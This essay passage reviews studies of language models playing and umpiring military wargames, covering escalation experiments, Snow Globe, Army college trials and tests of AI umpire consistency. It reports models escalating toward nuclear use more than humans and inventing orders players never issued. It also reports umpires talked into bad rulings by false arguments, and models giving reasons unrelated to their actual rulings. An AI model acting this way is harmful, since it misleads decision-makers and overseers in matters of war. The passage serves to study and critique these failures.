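Across the two moves, teams could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates that did not differ significantly from those of the human teams, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. These counts may overstate the similarity, because a comparison with only 48 human teams can miss moderate differences. A model that matches people on most actions can also still differ on whether to open fire, the action that starts a war. GPT-3.5, the oldest model and the closest match, was more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels. Including the president's priorities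 in its briefing made it fire more often, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

After restraint in the first move, the models also turned aggressive in the second more often than human teams did. Human teams did so 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when the researchers told the models that the players had to debate. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. This casts doubt on building a Red cell from personality descriptions, as Wolfe does in suggesting that the AI playing Russia would be more realistic if given a profile of its leader's personality.

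Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to produce better discussions, but doubted that more training would remove the models' unpredictable strategic preferences. The study's scores are weak evidence about a 2026 model, but a designer could run the same comparison on one before using it as a player.

### What AI-played games are evidence of

In a more recent experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three advanced models play nuclear crises against each other. Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They do not think such data about models reveals much about how people would fight a nuclear war. They see wargames as a way to study human judgment, with much of the value coming from the debrief, when players explain what they were thinking.

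The suspected reason models escalate is their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

Cohen (2026) adds in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that human players forget things, hold grudges against the facilitator and like some players more than others, and that these quirks help a game resemble real decisions in war. This is a good reason not to replace human Blue players with AI when a sponsor wants to know how its own officers decide. The argument is weaker for Red, because an American consultant playing Beijing doesn't reproduce a Chinese general's quirks either.

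In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, accept that games played only by AI reveal much more about the models than about people. They still want to run such games, because governments are likely to consult AI in real crises and should know how it behaves in them. They also think it is fair to compare AI players with human players, whose moods and backgrounds no experiment can fully control, rather than with a perfect player.

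League and Dawson's own trial suggests that the setup matters a great deal. Two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again when Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's. Payne's models were given goals and chose moves from a menu, while theirs at first set their own goals and could write any move.

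League and Dawson cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose an experiment that keeps the scenario and model version fixed and varies only the goals and how players enter moves. If nuclear use rises whenever the game sets the goal, with or without a menu of moves, then earlier experiments measured the instructions more than the model. Wolfe's overly careful Russia, which played under a penalty for escalation, would fit that explanation.

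A few hundred runs would be enough for this experiment because its subject is the model, but they would not show what leaders would do. All the runs use one model with the same training and prompt, so they differ mainly because the software picks some words at random. A study of five hundred leaders would capture some of their differences in upbringing, career, health and courage.

If the model strikes first in 450 of the 500 runs, the sponsor has learned that this model, with this prompt, does so about 90% of the time. If only 100 of 500 real leaders would strike first, no number of further runs would reveal the difference, just as repeating the convoy battle could not correct the torpedo data. League and Dawson point out that adding other companies' models would help expose one model's quirks. But agreement between the models would not be independent confirmation, because they are trained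 on much of the same text.

The results therefore have to be checked against something outside the models. League and Dawson suggest mathematically optimal play, human players and historical crises. History offers no check for nuclear war, and elsewhere it is a tricky test because a model may simply repeat what it has read. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened earlier.

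They also want researchers to prevent vendor updates during a study. Such updates also limit what the Futures Lab can achieve by publishing prompts, since an updated model may play Beijing differently when given the same prompt.

Panda and Reddie would rather use language models to help a human Red team think through the adversary's likely responses, with people still choosing the moves. This saves less money than a machine player, but analysts can ask the human players why Red did something strange.

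## AI as umpire: language-model rulings, British defense research and the warnings

AFSIM can calculate the outcome of a torpedo attack, but not how neutral countries react when Blue announces that its convoy carries medical supplies. For moves like that, some designers let a language model write the ruling itself.

### How Snow Globe rules on a move

Snow Globe comes from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, an investment organization that works with the CIA. Hogan and Brennen (2024) published its design, along with the code, in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. An agent called "control" acts as umpire.

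Control gives each player the history of the game so far, a list of text entries. If the sides have secrets from each other, each gets its own incomplete version. The players, who can be people or AI agents, write down what they will do without seeing each other's plans. Control then gives the plans to a language model and tells it to combine them into "a cohesive narrative" of the period the move covers, such as the next month. That narrative is the ruling, and the next move starts from it.

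Suppose Blue takes the southern route and announces its medical cargo, while Red waits in the south but orders its captains to avoid a scandal. The model might write that a neutral government demands an inspection, that the convoy loses a day, and that a submarine sinks one straggler. The model would invent the delay and the sinking without using a table. A further instruction, "Include unexpected consequences," makes the model add events that no leader ordered, such as a riot or a terrorist attack. Hogan and Brennen found it surprisingly easy to get such events.

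In most poor rulings, the model repeated itself from one move to the next or invented plans the players never submitted. Even so, Hogan and Brennen consider hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, essential to this kind of game. The CIA journal article on Snow Globe, which they later helped write, calls it "hallucination with purpose."

They have a point, because a battle that never happened has no true result to look up. But inventing an order is different from inventing a storm. If a ruling has Blue sending its escorts home when Blue gave no such order, the game no longer tests the decision the sponsor wanted to study. Players can catch that error by comparing the ruling with their own orders, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the loss of one straggling ship is reasonable.

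In one demonstration, Hogan and Brennen had AI agents play the leaders of two fictional countries with a disputed province. They ran each pairing of doves and hawks 20 times. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, four times with one dove and one hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. They treat this pattern as a sign of realism but warn against trusting the raw probabilities.

The counts do not show who started the wars. Both doves had instructions to avoid war at all costs, so the umpire may have introduced the attack in their one conflict. Anyone with the game records could check this by counting the runs in which the ruling included an attack but neither plan did.

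The CIA's game in April 2025 tested AI assistants that advised six human players, so it doesn't settle how good the rulings are either. According to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, everyone who answered the survey afterwards agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate," but the survey didn't check whether it was. The average score of 4.25 out of 5 and the repeated use of "three-quarters" suggest that only four people answered. Only one player, the most experienced with AI, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on players to question an AI umpire.

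### Two Army classrooms

The US Army War College tried language models as umpires' assistants in academic year 2026 but kept its instructors in charge. A few seminars played Pacific Strategy, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The college's earlier games had strict rules, took a lot of work to umpire and produced mixed results.

In the new procedure described in War Room, each student team briefed its plan for half an hour and handed in a map and usually five to ten pages of text. The instructors discussed the major results, then loaded both plans into a language model that already had the scenario and course material. The model looked for places where the plans conflicted, recommended an outcome, and drafted a timeline and an intelligence report.

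When the plans led to large-scale combat, the instructors decided who won and the model estimated the losses. In its account of one Chinese assault, the southern landing failed and about 70% of two amphibious brigades were lost. A bad estimate can do less harm when the winner is already decided, but it can still affect what happens next, because a team that could try again after losing 30% of its landing force probably couldn't after losing 70%.

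The instructors gave the model no criteria for recommending outcomes, so it used its own: how each plan balanced risk against decisiveness, how well it combined different kinds of forces, and how it handled allies. These resembled the curriculum, which is useful in a classroom, but they are also what a teacher looks for in a paper. A model that compares two documents may favor the better-written one.

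The students got the main results straight away and a detailed report 30 to 60 minutes later. They spent their time planning instead of learning rules. The instructors called the results "universally positive" but did not publish a comparison with seminars that played without AI, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The model sometimes hallucinated, and instructors had to edit its reports. Ask Sage, the government-provided system, kept freezing and losing information, so the groups switched to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, often on instructors' own subscriptions. The material was unclassified, but the instructors worried that it could reveal how American officers think, and they want a model on a closed network. Questions about basic facts also kept coming up, such as how far a carrier can travel in 72 hours. The instructors recommend agreeing on such figures beforehand so that competitive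 students have less to dispute. This would add a small rulebook to a game designed to run without one.

On November 12, 2025, the Army Command and General Staff College had two groups of 16 officers play a wargame of a Pacific campaign with an AI agent that had the scenario, military doctrine and tables of missile hit probabilities. The agent ruled first, and the officers then corrected it.

*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written for Small Wars Journal by instructors and students who took part, reports nine turns in under three hours. Teams working by hand managed one or two each. The article calls this a fivefold gain, but the nine turns are a total for both groups, so if they played separately, each group's gain was between two and five times. The AI agent also spotted a coming fuel shortage at a staging base that supply officers had missed. This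 is perhaps the article's best result, because anyone can check it by adding up the fuel.

Officers huddled for 60 to 90 seconds over each ruling, though one person would need three to five minutes to read the typical 800 to 1,200 words. They may have divided up the reading, and they did catch errors. For instance, they raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated how many missiles would arrive at once. But 90 seconds is only enough time to notice a strange number, not to test whether a plausible one is right. In a 2026 War Room podcast, Army War College instructors Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf warned of the same risk in real planning, where machines may rush people into decisions.

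### British caution and a test of consistency

Anna Knack and Rosamund Powell had already put umpiring among AI's riskier uses in *Artificial Intelligence in Wargaming*, their 2023 report for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) summarizes the range of uses they identified, from jobs that existing software could do, such as transcribing speech, to "high-risk, high-reward" systems that would help generate courses of action and decide the results of moves.

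That ordering still makes sense even though the software has improved enormously. If a transcript looks wrong, someone can check it against the recording, but there is no recording to check an umpire's ruling against.

British umpires have developed ways to cope with this. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) collects several of them and applies them to AI. The *Influence Wargaming Handbook*, from the Ministry of Defence's doctrine center, advises umpires to state their reasons and how confident they are, to have someone argue against the ruling, and to compare the results of several techniques. It also suggests rotating the umpires.

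Tom Mouat, a British wargame designer, recommends a panel of umpires for high-level policy games. Each member judges the odds of a move independently, they all reveal their answers at once, and a small group takes the median so that an outlier has less influence. If four umpires put the chance that Blue's announcement draws a protest from a neutral party at 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%, the median is 35%, while the average would be 45%.

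Epstein tested how much these choices matter when the umpire is an AI. The test used 378 player actions from nine runs of an exercise built by Epstein's own organization, the Long Game Project, in which players followed scripts to investigate a cyber incident. A player claimed odds of success, the umpire turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result.

Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the umpire. With a roll of 12, an action succeeds if the umpire sets a target of 11, but the same action fails if the same umpire sets a target of 13 on a second try.

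When the AI could adjust a target from the rulebook, ruling again on the same actions changed 3% to 6% of outcomes. When it set the target alone, 14% to 16% changed, or more than 50 of the 378. Swapping between the two models tested, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, added about three percentage points, a difference too small for nine games to confirm. As Epstein says, some gap between the methods was bound to appear, because an umpire who starts from a fixed number has less room to vary. But the size of the gap suggests that a sponsor should worry at least as much about how freely the model may rule as about which model to buy.

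More worryingly, a panel of four AI umpires disagreed with the rulebook on 40 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only eight because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. A sponsor who looked only at the success rate would miss how much the choice of umpire mattered to a player whose convoy sank under one umpire and arrived under another. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed with every re-run and with most of the AI umpires.

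Mouat also recommends recording how far the panel members disagreed, but this did not help identify fragile rulings, possibly because AI umpires can all make the same mistake.

None of this measures whether the rulings were right, since even the rulebook, which is perfectly consistent, could be wrong. Players can also argue an AI umpire into a bad ruling. *Seduced by the Narrative* (2026) tested 20 models as umpires of text games and found that neither larger models nor those that reason step by step reliably resisted such attempts. False but logical-sounding arguments were the most effective.

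### Five failures and a demand for proof

*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that open-ended games are especially dangerous for language models because a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. The paper names five ways this can fail, each of which the convoy game can illustrate.

Decision laundering makes someone's choice look like a finding. For example, an admiral who already wants more escorts might commission a game in which the model rules that a lightly escorted convoy is sunk. Ministers are then briefed that "the wargame showed" a need for escorts. This can happen without anyone lying. The admiral's staff wrote the scenario and the prompt, but the briefing leaves out both.

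Adjudication opacity means that people cannot tell why a model produced a particular ruling. A ruling that Red sank two ships might stem from the sonar data, the phrasing of Blue's orders or a novel about U-boats in the model's training data. If an umpire asks for a reason, the model will generate one, but that reason may have had little to do with the ruling.

Role collapse happens when jobs that ought to be separate are combined. If one model writes Red's orders and also decides whether they work, the same assumptions shape both. Red may then send its submarines exactly where those assumptions favor submarines, causing Blue to lose.

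In escalation through adjudication, the umpire's ruling escalates a conflict that neither side chose to escalate. For example, Blue fires a warning shot and Red orders its submarines to withdraw. The model adds drama by having one captain ignore the order and sink a destroyer, so the next move begins with the two sides at war. Snow Globe's request for unexpected consequences encourages such rulings. Real captains do sometimes disobey, so a designer shouldn't ban these events, but the record should show that the umpire introduced them.

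Failure of strategic imagination is harder to notice because the missing options never come up. For example, Red's best move might be to bribe the island's harbor pilots, but a model trained on many accounts of convoy battles may keep sending submarines. It may also rule that a bribe fails when a human player tries one.

Matlin concludes that no game using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence and open to checking by outsiders, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Until such a case exists, Matlin would use open-ended games to look for faults in AI agents that might influence real decisions, not to decide policy. Passing ordinary benchmarks or one of these games would not count as a safety case.

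Human umpires, however, have most of the same faults. In the Cold War game that Reid Pauly described, a nuclear strike went ahead before Red had ordered it. Epstein cites Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist in the validity of wargames, who calls the umpire "the dominant player" because whoever decides the results controls everyone else's reality. Umpires also break their own rules when they lose track of their assumptions. Yet sponsors don't ask for a safety case before acting on a game run by people.

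AI umpires are also easier to examine in some respects. An analyst can give a model the same move twenty times and count how often the ruling changes, whereas a human umpire would remember the earlier rounds. League and Dawson point out that AI play can record the umpire's decisions more fully than a human game does. Such a record doesn't fully explain the rulings, but it lets a reviewer find the point where the captain disobeyed.

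This reply supports checking human umpires more than it supports trusting AI ones. The retired colonels spoil only the games they attend, while a single model could umpire hundreds of games for several commands, with the same bias in all of them.

Matlin's rule seems too broad if it treats every use alike. A model that transcribes the debrief doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that decides whether the enemy uses nuclear weapons. Delaying a classroom exercise for a safety case would also be strange when an instructor is there to correct the rulings, unless the students' plan will then go to a real headquarters. Matlin's demand is reasonable for an analytical game whose result may change a war plan, and parts of it are easy to meet. Epstein proposes that anyone using an AI judge publish a short statement of how it ruled, how often it disagreed with itself, and how many rulings each conclusion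 rests on. A defense sponsor could already ask for the same statement, and could reject any finding that doesn't hold when the model rules again.

The usual compromise is to have the model draft a ruling and a person decide. How well this works depends largely on whether the person or the model makes a judgment first. At the Army War College, the instructors chose the winner of a major battle before the model estimated the losses. At the Command and General Staff College, the officers started from the model's finished ruling, with its tables and confidently stated percentages, and had about a minute to object. An umpire who writes down a result before reading the model's draft can compare the two. This extra step takes time, but it is needed only for rulings that could change the game's conclusion.
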